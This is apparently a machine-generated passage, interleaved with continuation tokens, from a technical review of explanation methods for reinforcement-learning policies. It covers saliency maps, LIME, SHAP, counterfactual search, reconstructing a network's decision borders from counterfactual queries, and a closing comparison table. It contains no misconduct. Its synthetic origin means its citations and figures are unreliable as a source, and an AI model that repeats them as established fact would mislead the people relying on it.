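Lim and colleagues tested their method by adding an image's pixels in order of importance and measuring how quickly the classifier recognised the image. Their method scored 0.936, compared with 0.928 for the next best method and 0.822 for the plain gradient. When they removed pixels instead, two older methods did slightly better. Both this paper and Satkiewicz's used image classifiers, so their results don't show how well the methods would explain a policy.

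For agents that play from pictures, researchers often display attributions as a saliency map, which highlights the important parts of the screen. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested interpretations of these maps by changing the game. In Breakout, the maps had suggested that agents learn to aim at tunnels through the wall of bricks. When the researchers moved the bricks and the tunnel, the highlighting did not consistently move with them. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses that experiments can test.

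LIME and SHAP only need to query the policy. LIME draws random states around the actual one, computes the policy's output in each, and fits a linear function that gives closer states more weight. The result depends on how widely LIME samples. If both of the boat's inputs are 0.9 and LIME samples each within 0.5 of that value, the policy outputs KEEP in every sampled state, so LIME assigns no importance to either input.

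SHAP calculates the Shapley values introduced earlier. For n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over the sets C of other inputs, and v(C) is the average output when only the inputs in C are known. For the boat, let v be the probability of KEEP when unknown inputs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4. At (0.9, 0.9), this is 0.22 with nothing known, 0.5 with one input known and 1 with both. Each input therefore gets ½(0.5 − 0.22) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.39.

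These values do not measure how close the decision is to changing. At (1.5, 0.5), the value for the waves is 0.45 and the value for the closing speed is 0.33, but the closing speed has to rise by only 0.5 to change the action, while the waves have to rise by 1.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) applies Shapley values to agents that play Atari games. The method groups states with similar values, finds points between the groups, records which action the policy takes at each point, and fits a tree to those actions. One of the paper's formulas averages the numbers assigned to the actions. This makes sense for two actions coded −1 and 1, but with nine actions the result depends on an arbitrary numbering. A second formula avoids this problem by averaging the probability of one action.

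The resulting tree has few tests, but the first is whether "feature 12" is at most 14,173.283. The features come from an image-processing network and have no names, so a player would learn little from the tree. Geometric explanations of the same agent would have the same problem.

An attribution also can't guarantee an action, as the tests of LIME and SHAP by Bassan and colleagues showed.

### Counterfactuals without the weights

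A program can look for a counterfactual state by trying different inputs and checking which action the policy chooses. For the boat, testing every multiple of 0.1 in both inputs takes 1,681 queries and finds a SLOW state close to the nearest one. With ten inputs, the same grid would need more than 10¹⁶ queries, so practical methods search selectively. RACCER and its successors look only at states that the agent can reach, so they need a simulator as well as the policy.

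Generative methods learn what realistic states look like. GANterfactual-RL, for example, trains one network to turn a state into a similar one where the agent would take the target action, and a second network to distinguish generated states from recorded ones. It trains on recorded states labelled with the agent's actions, so it also needs only queries. The bike-sharing test showed that it is fast once trained but can produce impossible states.

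Running the policy once is enough to check a proposed counterfactual, but not to show whether a closer one exists. No finite number of queries can prove that a continuous policy never takes an action. For example, if the boat is in the bay where it never stops, someone querying the policy can conclude only that they haven't found a STOP state yet.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* tested its search for better action sequences on simulated diabetes control and Lunar Lander, so *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* is wrong to say that such work has been limited to settings like grid worlds and Atari games. Users can require the alternative sequence to follow a fixed policy in certain states, which could rule out advice that breaks a known rule.

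With continuous actions, a question such as "why not SLOW?" has to refer to a range, for instance "why didn't the rudder turn more than ten degrees?" Region geometry can handle such questions because the rudder angle is a linear function of the state within each region, which makes the condition one more linear inequality.

### Recovering the regions from queries

If a supplier keeps the weights secret, a customer might try to reconstruct the network's borders from its outputs. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, show that a nearest counterfactual reveals a point on the border and, if the border is smooth there, its direction at that point. The direction can be found because the line from the actual state to its nearest counterfactual meets a smooth border at a right angle.

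For the boat, the nearest SLOW state to (0.9, 0.9) is (1.5, 1.5), so the border there must be x₁ + x₂ = 3. Finding the nearest SLOW state to (1.5, 0.5) gives the border x₁ = 2, and doing the same for (0.5, 1.5) gives x₂ = 2. Three well-chosen starting states are enough to reconstruct the whole KEEP area.

Corners can mislead the customer. From (2.5, 1.2), where the boat slows down, the nearest KEEP state is at the corner (2, 1). The line to it isn't perpendicular to any part of the border, so the customer would infer a border that doesn't exist.

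For questions about random states, Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells and give a lower limit on the chance of complete success:

P ≥ 1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ

Here k is the number of cells the border passes through, n is the number of questions, and v is the smallest share of states whose nearest counterfactual falls in any one of those cells. The boat's KEEP border has only three straight pieces, and k can count these instead of cells. Each piece is the nearest part of the border for at least 7% of the square, so 60 random questions would find all three with probability at least 96%. A complicated border has more pieces, and some may be the nearest for very few states.

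Practical methods for generating counterfactuals rarely find the exact nearest one, so Dissanayake and Dutta also train a copy using a method that assumes only that the counterfactuals are close to the border. With 400 queries to networks with 30 hidden neurons, the copies' outputs matched the originals' on 90% to 99% of inputs, depending on the data set and on whether the copy had the same architecture.

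This recovers the borders between actions, but actions alone can't reveal a border between linear regions that doesn't affect the action, such as x₁ = 1 in calm water. If the supplier also reveals the scores, the customer can look for bends in them. With the waves at 0.9, SLOW's score is flat up to a closing speed of 1 and then rises, so the customer can locate the border by repeatedly halving the interval around the bend. This search could still miss a small region between the tested points, so an explanation based on the recovered regions may be very accurate, but it can't have the York method's guarantee.

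The supplier could instead run the York program and send customers only the answers. This would only partly protect the weights, because each answer contains some of the region's borders. At (0.9, 0.9), the conditions x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 reveal the thresholds of two of the boat's three neurons.

### Choosing a method

Region geometry is the best choice when someone needs to know exactly where a decision changes, the weights are available, and the policy is a small ReLU network with a few meaningful inputs, as in an investigation into why a controller turned a ship. For a controller that works from camera images, a saliency map or a generated picture is easier to understand, although neither guarantees anything about the action in other states. If the designers are still free to choose the controller, they should try a small tree first. If it performs well enough, they can use it instead of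 the network and don't have to check whether the tree matches the network's behavior.

Sufficient reasons are better than region geometry for finding which inputs could have been ignored, and action-influence models are better for explaining what an action was expected to achieve. The table compares the main options for a network with n hidden neurons.

| Method | Needs | Returns | Guarantee | Cost |
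|---|---|---|---|---|
| York method, repaired | Weights and input limits | Inequalities for one decision | Exact in every state covered, up to numerical tolerance | About n small linear programs for "why"; exponential in the worst case for "why not" |
| Trained tree | Queries and a simulator | A tree for the whole policy | None about the network | Many recorded runs, then almost nothing |
| Exact oblique tree | Weights | A tree for the whole policy | Exact until someone prunes it by observed use | Up to 2ⁿ branches, before comparing scores |
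| Gradient | Weights | One number per input | Exact for tiny changes only | About one run of the network forwards and one backwards |
| LIME and SHAP | Queries | One number per input | None about the action | Often hundreds or thousands of queries per decision |
| Counterfactual search | Queries, often with a simulator | A state or sequence of actions | One run can check the result, but not that it is the nearest | Seconds to minutes for each state in the bike-sharing test |
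| Generative counterfactuals | Queries and recorded states | A realistic-looking state | One run can check the action, but the state may be impossible | About 14 hours of training in the bike-sharing test, then under a millisecond each |
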